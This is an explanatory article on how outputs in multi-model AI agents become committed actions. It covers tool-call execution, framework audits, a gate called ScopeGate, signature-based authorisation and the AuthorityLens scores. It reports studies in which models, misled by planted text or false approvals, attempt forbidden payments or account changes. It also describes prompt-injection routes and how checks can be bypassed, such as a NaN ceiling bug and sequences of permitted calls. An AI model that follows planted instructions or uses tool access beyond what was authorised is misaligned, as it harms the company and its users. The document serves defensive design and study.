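# Which component's output commits a multi-model AI system to an action

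## What it means for one output to commit a system

A multi-model AI system is software in which two or more AI models work on the same task and pass results to one another, usually through ordinary program code and sometimes with a person approving certain steps. Coding agents, customer-service assistants and office assistants often work this way, although the user sees a single chat window. Engineers also use the broader term compound AI system, which *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes as models, algorithms and tools joined by explicit control logic. The models predict, classify and generate. The algorithms are ordinary code that dispatches requests, evaluates outputs and enforces constraints. The tools give access to databases, search indices or code execution. The control logic determines which part handles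 a given input and how the results combine.

Before a multi-model system sends money or deletes a file, several of its components produce outputs, such as a summary, a plan, a verdict, and a command. Preventing another bad payment requires knowing which of these outputs made the system act, and their order in a log is not enough to determine that.

### How a language model acts

A language model takes in text, and often images, and writes text, which can't by itself do things like move money. To let a model act, a developer gives it a list of tools with a description of each. The model can then write a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Other software runs the tool and puts the result back into the model's input. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's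 *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps: the application sends a request with the available tools, receives a tool call, runs code with the call's arguments, sends the result back, and receives either a final answer or more calls. One of its example tools issues refunds for lost orders. A model that works through a task in such a loop is an agent, and software frameworks differ in where they let a developer interrupt an agent.

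### A claim for 100 dollars

Suppose a company runs an expense assistant with four components (a component is any part of a system that produces an output others use). A receipt model turns photographed receipts into short summaries. An orchestrator, a model that splits up a task and assigns the parts, manages each claim. A third model, the reviewer, checks what the orchestrator proposes and replies with an approval or an objection. The payment tool is ordinary code with access to the company's bank account. An employee claims 100 dollars for a hotel deposit and attaches the receipt.

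1. The receipt model writes a summary: hotel deposit, 100 dollars, paid by the employee. The summary leaves out the last line of the receipt, which records that the hotel returned the deposit at checkout.
2. The orchestrator compares the summary with the travel policy and drafts a payment of 100 dollars.
3. The reviewer gets the draft and the summary, but not the photograph, and replies to the orchestrator that the payment fits the policy.
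4. The orchestrator writes a payment call with the employee's account number and the amount.
5. The payment tool runs the call, and the bank transfers 100 dollars that the company did not owe.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist that output, decision and action are three separate events. The output is a text, such as "process the refund". The decision comes when a planning component adopts that text as its next step, and the action comes when a tool runs with credentials that let it move money. In the expense assistant, the summary, the draft and the verdict are all outputs. The decision comes at step 4, where the orchestrator adopts its own draft, and the action at step 5. Darapaneni and colleagues hold that a system which feeds model text straight into a tool has no governance at all, even if filters surround it.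 That goes a little far, since a spending cap on the bank account would still limit the loss. But a developer can put a check at each of the three events, and a design that merges them loses most of those opportunities.

A proposal is an output that requests an action but does not carry it out, like the draft at step 2. The commit is the step at which the action takes effect outside the system, here the bank transfer. An output is binding if the action goes ahead after it and no later component can block the action, and advisory if later components may ignore it. An output is decisive if a different output in its place would have changed the action, whether or not it was binding.

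The orchestrator's payment call at step 4 was binding because the payment tool runs any call it receives. The reviewer's verdict was advisory because it went back to the orchestrator, and nothing in the software stopped the orchestrator from paying despite an objection. The receipt model's summary was also advisory, but it was decisive because it left out the refund line. With that line, the orchestrator would have determined that no payment was due. The mistake therefore came from the receipt model, and a company that rewrote the orchestrator's instructions would be repairing a component that had handled its input correctly.

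### Finding the decisive output

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines a decisive output in failed runs of systems where one agent acts at each step. An agent's mistake at a given step is a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps free to adjust. When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues take the earliest as the principal cause.

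This definition picks out the summary in the expense case. A refusal at step 3 could also have stopped the payment, but the definition probably does not pick out the reviewer's verdict, because it covers only mistakes and the reviewer, who saw only the summary, arguably made none. The broader term "decisive output" does cover the verdict if the orchestrator acts on objections. It also applies to actions that turned out well. Choosing the earliest error is a labelling convention, and an engineer may still find it easier to show the reviewer the photograph than to improve the receipt model.

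The decisive step in a failure often comes before the one where trouble becomes visible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the final symptom, since the symptom may be a late consequence of an earlier error. Tracing a failure to its decisive step is hard for people too. Three experts who labelled failure logs from 127 systems for Zhang and colleagues spent about 84 hours in total on 184 labelling tasks, and each was unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of the labels.

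Language models are partly random and may summarize the same receipt well on one run and badly on the next, so "what would have happened otherwise" has no single answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reruns a step under the same random policy and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. If fresh summaries included the refund line nine times in ten, and the payment then nearly always stopped, the original summary mattered a great deal. If they included it once in fifty, the problem is less that one output than the receipt model's general ability to read receipts. The test can also miss errors when either of two is enough to cause the action. Suppose two receipt models both omit the refund, and the system pays if either reports a valid expense. Correcting one summary doesn't stop the payment, so neither error passes the test, although together they caused the payment.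 For interactions between steps, *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values from game theory, which average one element's effect over the different combinations of the others.

### Binding for which action, in which configuration

Whether an output binds depends on how the developers have connected the components. Suppose their only change to the expense assistant is that the payment tool now holds every call until the reviewer approves it. The orchestrator writes the same payment call as before, but the call is now only a proposal, and the reviewer's approval is binding. Suppose instead that they add a gate, a fixed rule in ordinary code that checks a proposal before the commit, and that the gate blocks any payment without a signed approval from the finance department. Then none of the three models can bind the company to a payment by itself.

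Which model is in charge also depends on the action. In any of these configurations, the orchestrator might be free to email the employee that the money is on its way. Its output would then be binding for the email, even where it is only a proposal for the payment.

The same contrast exists in commercial products. Anthropic leaves some tools to the developer's own software, which can decline to run a call from the model. Anthropic's servers run others, such as web search, and these have usually finished by the time the developer's application receives the response, when it is too late for the application to refuse the call.

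Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measured how much the actions that models propose can differ from those a system commits. Their example is also a 100-dollar reimbursement, with no approval in the official record. They distinguish the routes by which messages travel, the parties whose signatures authorise an action, and the access that agents have to tools. A route to a tool is guarded if the tool checks the authorisation before acting, and unguarded otherwise. In one study of 48 synthetic tasks, they gave four models claims with invalid proofs of approval. Llama 4 Maverick requested the forbidden action in 54.2 per cent of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The guarded tool committed none of the requests, because it is built to reject invalid proofs. Judged only by the commits,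 all four models would have seemed equally safe, although the same requests would have gone through on an unguarded route.

*Global Coherence* (2026) states, as a theorem of sorts, that if the software that checks proposals holds a sufficient record of the facts and checks each proposal against the current record in one indivisible step, then every accepted proposal is valid, however weak the model behind it. This guarantee depends mostly on the record being sufficient. The expense company's records contain the claim and the policy but not the hotel's refund, so a gate that consulted them would let the 100 dollars through. Zhu and colleagues found an equivalent problem with signatures. In a check on a single model, false claims passed the gate once there were enough compromised signers to satisfy the approval policy, because a valid signature shows who endorsed a claim, not whether the claim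 is true.

### Older ideas about authority

Computer security took up these questions decades before language models. A component's authority is what it is permitted to do, as distinct from what it is technically able to do. The expense company's orchestrator may be able to pay any account but have authority to pay only employees. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. A principal can be a person, an agent or a service. Formal measures of authority build on this idea by counting how many principals must go wrong before a false claim can take effect.

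A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler could write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and permits its use, so that users could hand over only files they were entitled to write. The payment tool is the same kind of deputy, because every call uses the company's authority over the bank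 account, regardless of whose text led to the call.

Separation of duty divides a sensitive operation among several people so that none of them can complete it alone. For example, the clerk who records an invoice should not also authorise its payment. Accountants practised this long before David Clark and David Wilson made it a central rule of commercial computer security in their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. In the expense assistant, the reviewer receives only what the receipt model wrote, so one omission gets past the receipt model, the orchestrator and the reviewer, even though involving all three before payment seems to follow the rule.

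Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 and concluded that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. A gate on the payment tool achieves little if the orchestrator can also open the bank's website in a browser. Zhu and colleagues report zero commits, a result that likewise depends on there being no such second route.

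In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material a model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the injection direct when the text arrives in a user's query and indirect when it arrives in a tool's result.

Darapaneni and colleagues show how injection produces confused deputies in a chain of agents. In their example, a citizen sends a complaint to an Indian revenue department with a scanned attachment. The attachment contains an instruction to issue a refund of 5,000 rupees and close the file, written in text that a model can read but a person cannot see. An intake agent summarises the attachment faithfully. A second agent treats the summary as part of the file and requests the refund, and a third agent holds the refund tool. No agent malfunctions in the ordinary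 sense, and the decisive text comes from outside the system.

### Common designs

The table shows how each common design is usually arranged. An orchestrator delegates parts of a task to models called subagents. A router picks one model for each request, and a cascade calls a cheaper model first, then a stronger one only if needed.

| Design | Who proposes | Who can refuse | What commits |
|---|---|---|---|
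| Single agent with tools | The model | The software that runs the tool, if it includes a check | The tool running the call |
| Orchestrator with subagents | Subagents and orchestrator | The orchestrator, except where a subagent has tools of its own | A call from whichever agent has the tool |
| Planner with critic | The planner | The critic, if execution waits for its verdict | The executing component's tool call |
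| Vote | Each voting model | Enough voters to defeat the proposal | A call that follows the winning result |
| Router | The model that the router picks | Usually nobody after the routing step | The chosen model's call |
| Cascade | The cheaper model, then perhaps the stronger one | The rule that accepts or rejects the first answer | A call based on the accepted answer |
| Approval by a person or reviewer | The acting model | The approver, and any gate behind the approver | The tool running the approved call |

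A human's approval does not always commit the system to an action. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) describes a design in which a person can authorise a new action or change a rule, but cannot override a failed check, and whatever the person approves has to go through the gate again. Many products instead release the action as soon as someone clicks "approve", which makes that click the binding output.

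## How a model's tool call becomes an action

In the expense assistant, the orchestrator wrote a payment call and the bank then transferred 100 dollars. Between those two events, ordinary code read the call, found the payment function, checked the form of its arguments and ran the function with the company's credentials. Several popular agent frameworks do not check by default whether this payment to this account is allowed, so whether that check happens depends on the developer.

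### From text to execution

Suppose the payment function takes an account and an amount. The developer describes it to the model in a schema that gives its name, its purpose and the type of each argument. Anthropic explains that the model receives this schema and later the function's result, but never its code. A typical call has five steps.

1. The model writes the name `send_payment`, an account number and the amount 100. OpenAI's models return the arguments as a string in JSON, a common notation for structured data, with an identifier that ties the call to its later result. One response can contain several calls.
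2. The application parses the string, which turns the text into values that code can use.
3. The application looks up the name in a table of functions. If the model has invented a name, the lookup fails.
4. Many applications compare the arguments with the schema, and reject a missing account number or an amount written in words.
5. The application runs the function, which adds the company's access key and sends the request to the bank. The commit comes when the bank carries out the transfer.

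LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, handles both lookup and execution in one component, ToolNode. LangChain's reference page *ToolNode* lists the component's parts, including a table called `tools_by_name`. When a model supplies invalid arguments, ToolNode by default sends back an error message so that the model can try again, so a failed format check often only delays a call. ToolNode also accepts a call with no model message around it, which is useful for testing, and it runs any well-formed call the same way regardless of who wrote it.

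OpenAI's strict mode makes a model's arguments fit the schema. This removes a common source of crashes, but the arguments can still be wrong. For example, a call could contain a stranger's account number instead of an employee's, since both have the same format.

The access key at step 5 limits what the payment service will accept. *Restricted API keys*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, warns that any person, agent or system with an account's secret key can do anything in that account, including issuing refunds and triggering payouts. The model's calls can use the key without the model seeing it.

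A developer can also prevent the model from setting some values. OpenAI advises against having the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If a customer has picked an order from a menu, the code should supply the order number to the refund function instead of the model. OpenAI lists this among its tips for reliable function calling, but it is also a security measure. If the expense assistant's code took the account number from the employee's login, the orchestrator could still make a payment that the company didn't owe, but it couldn't send the money to anyone except that employee.

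### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an agent can call, while per-call authorisation determines whether a particular call, with its actual argument values, may go ahead for a given user and session.

Most familiar controls are capability gating. OpenAI lets a developer restrict a request to a subset of the available tools. A restricted Stripe key has a permission of none, read or write for each type of resource. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, a library that connects agents to a Stripe account, makes tools available according to those permissions. These controls apply equally to a payment of $100 and one of $100,000.

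An attacker who plants text in an invoice can usually rely on the existing payment tool and only has to get the model to write a different account number. If the code checks only the tool's name and the arguments' format, the model's output serves as both the request and the permission for it, and the payment tool becomes a confused deputy.

### What the frameworks check by default

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another agent framework) and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, at fixed versions. The audit looked for a fixed check on a call's concrete values that runs between the model's output and the side effect and blocks the call if anything goes wrong. All three had capability gating by default, but none had this check.

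In LangChain's older design, a parser extracts the tool's name and input from the model's text, and a dispatcher finds the tool and runs it. LangGraph's ToolNode does much the same. LangChain lets developers attach callbacks, functions that run when a certain event occurs, but a callback's return value does not block the call. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes it the model's values. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex sends the model a "not found" message and raises no security alert. The Stripe toolkit applies a list of permitted actions and the API key's permissions, then forwards whatever amount, currency, customer and redirect address the model supplied.

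To show that the gap was real, Mellafe Zuvic replaced the model with a fixed tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal dispatch made the change in a mock payment system, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

These findings concern the products' default behavior. Developers can wrap each call in extra code through ToolNode's optional hook, which is empty by default. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documents an add-on that pauses chosen calls for a person to review and can test the calls' arguments first. Mellafe Zuvic treats the results as a case for safer defaults and reports no specific vulnerability in any of the products.

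A second audit, *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), reached a similar result. It checked LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen against eight requirements, such as short-lived credentials and authorisation by code outside the model. None of the three frameworks met any of the requirements by default. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells this kind of security product. They tested LangGraph by running a real agent graph with a scripted agent in place of the model, and the unauthorised calls executed. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they only read the code. LangGraph is the only framework that both they and Mellafe Zuvic audited, so most of the individual findings rest on a single reading of the code.

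A fairly innocent explanation for the missing check is that framework developers can't know which accounts a given company pays or how much it is willing to refund, so someone at the company has to write those rules. The check need not add much delay. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 microseconds per decision for their own gate on a laptop, while a model's response takes hundreds of milliseconds or more.

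The same gap exists in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, current as of April 2026, explains that an agent's software sends the model's chosen tool and arguments to a server, which runs the tool, and that this process has no built-in point for applying a policy. Microsoft also tested giving the model the rules as instructions instead, and found a policy violation rate of 26.67 per cent on 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial.

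A service that moves money can run the check itself, whatever the framework's defaults are. Stripe's remote MCP server, whose internals Mellafe Zuvic did not audit, offers a tool called `stripe_api_write` that covers refunds, coupons, invoices and much else, so a user who permits the tool by name permits all of them. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that the server therefore bases its requirement for human confirmation on the action as well as the tool's name. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists default rules that pause refunds, payouts and outbound payments made with the special keys Stripe issues to agents, and an administrator can make a rule depend on the amount. The default rules do not cover a change of bank account, the kind of action in Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, but an administrator can add a rule for it.

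How much a missing check matters depends on how often models write calls that it would have blocked. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with planted text that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. On average, the 15 flagship models attempted the action in 18.9 per cent of trials, and the 12 cheaper models, the kind a company might choose for high volumes, did so in 60.3 per cent. Rates varied widely within each group, and all the test cases came from one author's collection. In separate comparisons, the wording of the planted text made a large difference. Mistral Large, for example, attempted the action in 2.7 per cent of trials when the text was crude and in 45.9 per cent when it fitted the task. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, so they measure how often the rest of the system would have to stop the model.

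### The five checks of ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built a gate, ScopeGate, that sits between the model and its tools. No language model takes part in its decisions. For each call it runs five checks in order:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. A misspelled or newly discovered tool fails here.
2. Authorisation: each argument that the policy restricts must have a value on its list of allowed values. This is the check that the audited frameworks lack.
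3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the tool's ceiling.
4. Idempotency: if the policy requires it, the application must have supplied an idempotency key, a label by which a payment service can recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed everything above. Any error while checking also blocks it.

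For a payment tool t with amount a, ceiling c and restricted arguments k, the rule comes to this:

allow if t is in the policy, every args[k] is in its list Aₖ, 0 ≤ a ≤ c, and an idempotency key is present; otherwise deny.

The lists and ceilings must come from people or from records that no model can write to. Planted text can change the account number in a call, but it can't add that number to the list. Mellafe Zuvic applies this condition to every stage, including drafting the policy. If a company asked a model to compile its list of trusted suppliers from old emails, an attacker could get onto the list by sending an email.

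ScopeGate, like a gate that uses only the claim and the policy, would have allowed the mistaken 100-dollar payment because none of its five checks concerns the returned deposit. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing authorisation policies for agents, describes the general limit that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy.

The checks also treat each argument separately. If one list held every employee's account, ScopeGate would allow a payment for one employee's claim to go to a colleague. The company could prevent this by loading a separate list for each conversation. The ceiling applies to each call, so ten payments just under it would all pass if each had its key. Microsoft acknowledges a similar weakness in its gate for MCP tools, which checks calls one at a time and misses harmful sequences of permitted calls. Agenra's design includes quotas, which can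 limit repeated calls. An attempt uses up quota as soon as the monitor admits it, even if the tool then fails and the outcome is unknown.

### How ScopeGate performed

Mellafe Zuvic first sent ScopeGate the call that had gone through in LangChain. ScopeGate blocked it at the authorisation check because the attacker's account was not on the list. Mellafe Zuvic then sent a fixed suite of 48 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. Some disguised an account number with invisible characters or lookalike letters, while others altered a tool's name, used the wrong data type or left out the idempotency key.

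The test suite had earlier exposed a bug in a prototype of ScopeGate. The prototype blocked an amount if it was greater than the ceiling, but this check let through NaN ("not a number"), the special value computers use for the results of undefined calculations. Any size comparison with NaN is false, so the prototype did not block it. The corrected version requires the amount to lie within the range, and NaN fails that test. This mistake is easy to make even in a gate of only a few dozen lines, so a test suite is worth having even for a rule that looks obviously right.

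In an adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and was told why each time ScopeGate blocked a call. Of the 40 attempts, 29 were unauthorised calls, all of which ScopeGate blocked, nine were malformed, and two were harmless calls that it allowed. In a simulated payment service, GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.5-Air and Latam-GPT each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt.

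The zeros apply only to the attacks and attacker tested. A more persistent or stronger attacker might find another bug like the one with NaN. There is even less evidence that ScopeGate doesn't block legitimate work. It wrongly blocked none of ten legitimate calls from two models, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A company with thousands of suppliers, some of whom change banks every month, would probably care more about that error rate than about the attacks.

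### Three graphs

ScopeGate compares values with a list. A gate can also require proof that the right people have approved the action, an arrangement Zhu and colleagues studied in October 2026. They represent message routes, signers and tool access as three separate graphs.

The communication graph has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can send messages to the second. The authorisation graph lists, for each protected action, the groups of principals whose joint signatures authorise it. It is strictly a hypergraph, because it links groups of any size, not only pairs. The execution graph has an arrow from an agent to an action if the agent can request that action, and each arrow is flagged to show whether the tool checks a proof first.

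In the expense assistant, the receipt model has arrows only in the communication graph. It can't approve or request a payment, yet its summary was decisive. A finance manager who signs approvals but never uses the payment tool would appear in the authorisation graph but have no arrow to the payment in the execution graph.

On a guarded arrow, the tool commits the action only if the proof π passes this rule:

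Verifyₓ(π) = 1 if Bindₓ(π) and Fresh(π) hold, and some authorised group Q is contained in S(π); otherwise 0.

Bind requires the signatures to refer to this claim, this object and version, and this action, so that an approval for 100 dollars cannot be used for 1,000. Fresh requires the proof to be within its time limit, but does not test whether the approved facts are still true. S(π) is the set of different principals with authentic signatures on the proof, so a manager who signs twice counts once. The tool verifies the signatures itself. The model may read a description of the proof, but its conclusions from that description do not affect the result.

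### The authority cut

The authority cut of an action is the size of the smallest group that can authorise it:

κ(x) = the minimum of |Q| over all authorised groups Q.

Suppose only the finance manager can approve payments. The only group is {manager}, and the cut is 1. An attacker with the manager's signing key can produce a valid proof for any false claim.

Now suppose that any two of the manager, the accountant and the auditor must sign. The groups are {manager, accountant}, {manager, auditor} and {accountant, auditor}, and the cut is 2. If an attacker has only the manager's key, S(π) = {manager}, which contains none of the three groups, so Verify gives 0. If the attacker also has the auditor's key, S(π) contains {manager, auditor}, so Verify gives 1.

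A rule that requires both the manager and the accountant also has a cut of 2, but it is safer against stolen keys than the two-of-three rule. If an attacker had an independent one-in-ten chance of stealing each key, the rule with two named signers would fail 1 per cent of the time and the two-of-three rule 2.8 per cent, because any of three pairs would be enough. However, the two-of-three rule still works when one signer is on holiday. Fuller measures of coalitions account for such alternatives as well as the smallest group.

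Zhu and colleagues state that the cut assumes each principal controls its own key and nobody can forge or share one. They also assume that honest principals do not sign unsupported false claims, that compromised ones may sign anything well-formed, and that the tool cannot check for itself whether a claim is true. The assumption about honest signers is the most doubtful for a system of models. If three models each held a key and all relied on the receipt model's summary, one bad summary would be enough to make them sign for the returned deposit, even with no attacker and a calculated cut of 2.

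### Requests and commits

In the experiment with invalid proofs, each of the four models faced 240 cases in which the official record showed no approval. Llama 4 Maverick requested the forbidden action 130 times and Nemotron 3 Super 125 times, just over half the cases each, while GPT-5.4 requested it twice and Claude Sonnet 5 never. The tool refused all 257 requests. After Zhu and colleagues gave the models a current copy of the official record, the models chose a safe alternative, such as seeking confirmation, in all 257 cases.

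The design guaranteed zero commits, because every request had to pass Verify, which returns 0 for an invalid proof. The result therefore confirms only that the software worked as written. The request rates are more informative about the models, but they will become outdated as companies release new ones, while the rule will still reject invalid proofs.

Models can detect some defects in a proof but not others. In a further test with ten kinds of defect, only the reuse of an old proof clearly reduced forbidden requests in at least three of the four models. The reduction was 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. A date is visible in the text a model reads, but a forged signature may look exactly like a real one, and only the tool can test it.

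### Valid signatures on a false claim

Zhu and colleagues tested only Llama in their check of validly signed false claims. It faced 80 tasks under rules that required one signer, two signers, or two of three signers. When fewer signers were compromised than the rule required, Llama requested no false actions and the tool committed none. Once the number of compromised signers reached the requirement, Llama requested every false action and the tool committed them all.

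Real behaviour would probably not jump so cleanly from 0 to 100 per cent. Llama was the only model to pass the study's preliminary tests, which checked behaviour as well as answer format. In a separate experiment, the same model chose the protected action on 98.3 per cent of false claims that had no signature. Its avoidance of that action below the cut is therefore specific to this set-up, and the result is best read as a demonstration of how the gate works.

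An earlier study with Claude and Nemotron better shows how models respond to signing rules. The table shows how often each model requested a protected action when the claim of approval was false, not how often the system committed to one.

| Model | Signing rule | Authority cut | No compromised signers | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One signer | 1 | 0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
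| Claude Sonnet 5 | Two required signers | 2 | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Two of three | 2 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | One signer | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Two required signers | 2 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Two of three | 2 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Claude did not request the action until enough signers were compromised to make a valid proof of a false claim possible. Nemotron requested it in 40 to 50 per cent of cases even when every signer was honest and no such proof could exist. The cut limits which proofs an attacker can construct, but gives little indication of what a model will request.

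Under the two-of-three rule, Claude hardly acted at all. It went ahead in only 0.8 per cent of the cases where the approval was genuine, and in 3.3 per cent of the cases with enough compromised signers, which looks like the best result in the table for such cases. A company with such a system would pay almost no claims, real or false. The rule can't be the only cause, since Llama completed every genuine action under a two-of-three rule in its own study. Anyone who evaluates a gate therefore needs both figures for the particular model that will sit behind it.

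Signatures can change how often a model requests an action without improving its judgement. In one experiment, each task had a version with a true claim and a version with a false one, and the visible text was identical, so no model could tell them apart. When a message carried an authenticated delegation of authority, Claude's and Nemotron's requests for the protected action rose by roughly 33 to 42 percentage points on false claims and by similar amounts on true ones. In a different experiment, showing Nemotron a verified identity without any approval cut its requests on false claims from 50 per cent to zero, while metadata that conferred no authority raised them to 83.3 per cent. Because that metadata had no bearing on approval, Nemotron was responding at least partly to something other than who had approved the payment.

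The route a message took made little difference as long as its final wording stayed the same. Across 120 tasks and four models, none of 27 comparisons between routes reached the ten-point threshold that Zhu and colleagues had set in advance for a large difference. When intermediate agents could rewrite the message, outcomes changed in different directions. For one signing rule, switching from the first route to the fourth lowered the rate of committed false actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude, left Nemotron's unchanged and raised Llama's by 6.7. No large effect appeared in as many as three of the four models. The four routes differed in several ways at once, so it is unclear from these figures whether longer chains are worse.

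All of the tasks were synthetic, and the rates do not estimate how often deployed systems fail. The number of models tested also varied, with four in the routing and invalid-proof experiments, two in the table above and one in the 80-task check. Zhu and colleagues also tried to test all three graphs together, but set the results aside after finding badly formatted messages from the intermediate agents.

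They suggest, but did not test, a system that combines authenticated sources, approvals limited to a single action and an independent check of the facts. For the expense assistant, this check might mean comparing the claim with the employee's card statement, where the returned deposit would appear as a credit, before the payment tool runs.

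## Measuring which components can act alone

The authority cut counts the signatures that an action needs, but most coding agents do not use signatures. They control their models with named modes such as Plan or Full Access, permission lists, restricted environments and approval prompts, and the combined effect of these controls is seldom clear from a settings page. AuthorityLens, a method that Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, measures that effect. They listed 599 results that an agent might cause, such as a deleted file or a changed password. For each result, they identified the smallest groups of people and models that could cause it, and calculated three scores from those groups.

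### Outcomes and coalitions

AuthorityLens defines an outcome by what has changed, regardless of which tool changed it. Deleting a file counts if the file is gone and the files around it are intact. A deployment counts only if the running application has changed, and replacing a password or key counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does. Agents often have several ways to reach the same outcome, so a rule that blocks one of them may not prevent it.

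Here, a principal is a person or model that must itself act or give fresh approval for the outcome to happen. Ordinary code is not a principal. Gates, permission lists and sandboxes (restricted environments that limit which files and network addresses a program can reach) are part of the configuration and determine what the principals can do. An agent that only starts another agent doesn't count as a principal in what the second one does later, and neither does a person who granted a login last month.

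A set of principals is sufficient for an outcome if its members can bring it about without a decision from anyone else. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would make it insufficient. In the original expense assistant, {orchestrator} is a minimal sufficient coalition for a payment. The set {orchestrator, reviewer} is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal, because the orchestrator can pay without the reviewer.

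Coalitions identify the components whose outputs can commit the system to an action, but not which output was decisive in a particular run. The receipt model therefore belongs to no minimal coalition.

Agents can start and stop other agents while running, so the set of available principals changes. Chen and colleagues find the minimal coalitions for each situation a configuration allows, then pool them. If an assistant can delete a file alone in one situation and needs a reviewer in another, the pool contains both {assistant} and {assistant, reviewer}.

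### Three scores

Let N be the number of outcomes on the list and R the number that at least one coalition can bring about. Let m(x) be the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x, and d(p, x) the size of the smallest minimal coalition for x that includes principal p. Then:

System Authority = R / N

Authority Separation = the average of m(x) over the R possible outcomes

Principal Authority of p = (1 / N) × the sum of 1 / d(p, x) over all N outcomes

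An outcome adds 1 to the sum if p can bring it about alone, 1/2 if p needs one partner and 1/3 if p needs two. It adds nothing if p belongs to no minimal coalition for it. "Authority" in these scores has a broader meaning than it usually does in computer security, since it includes anything a principal can do under a configuration's rules, even if the developers never meant to permit it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the scores with three basic designs: one agent that acts alone, two agents that can each act alone, and an agent that needs a reviewer. The expense assistant can take all three forms. Suppose the list has only two outcomes, paying an employee and emailing the employee. At first the orchestrator can do both alone. The developers might then add a booking model with the same two tools, or they might make the payment tool wait for the reviewer's approval and leave email unrestricted.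 The last row of the table adds a version without the payment tool.

| Version | System Authority | Authority Separation | Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator alone | 2/2 = 1 | 1 | Orchestrator 1 |
| Booking model with the same tools | 2/2 = 1 | 1 | Orchestrator 1, booking model 1 |
| Reviewer must approve payments | 2/2 = 1 | (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 | Orchestrator (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75, reviewer (1/2 + 0)/2 = 0.25 |
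| No payment tool | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 | Orchestrator 0.5 |

Only the reviewer raises Authority Separation. Removing the tool lowers System Authority but leaves Authority Separation at 1, because Authority Separation is averaged only over outcomes that are still possible. A company that looked only at Authority Separation would miss that the version without the tool, which can't make payments, is the safest of the four.

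### Codex in Ask mode

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control over the company's coding agent, Codex: a sandbox that limits what Codex can technically do, and an approval policy that determines when it must ask. In Ask mode, Codex edits files and runs commands within the project folder by itself, and asks the user before doing anything beyond that.

Of the 599 outcomes, the assistant can bring about 318 alone and 279 with the user's approval. The other two, a password change and a group change within existing sessions, are impossible in this mode. The scores are:

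System Authority = 597/599 = 0.997

Authority Separation = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.467

Principal Authority of the assistant = (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764

Principal Authority of the user = (279/2)/599 = 0.233

The user's approval is necessary for 279 outcomes, or 47 per cent, so the user can stop any of them. The user's score is 23 per cent because it splits each of these outcomes between the user and the assistant. For questions about oversight, the count of 279 is probably more useful.

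### Comparison with voting power

Political scientists have measured the power of voters in committees for decades. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all orders in which voters could join a coalition one at a time where that voter's arrival makes it a winning one. For the Banzhaf index, political scientists count the winning coalitions that would lose if a given voter left, and compare voters by those counts.

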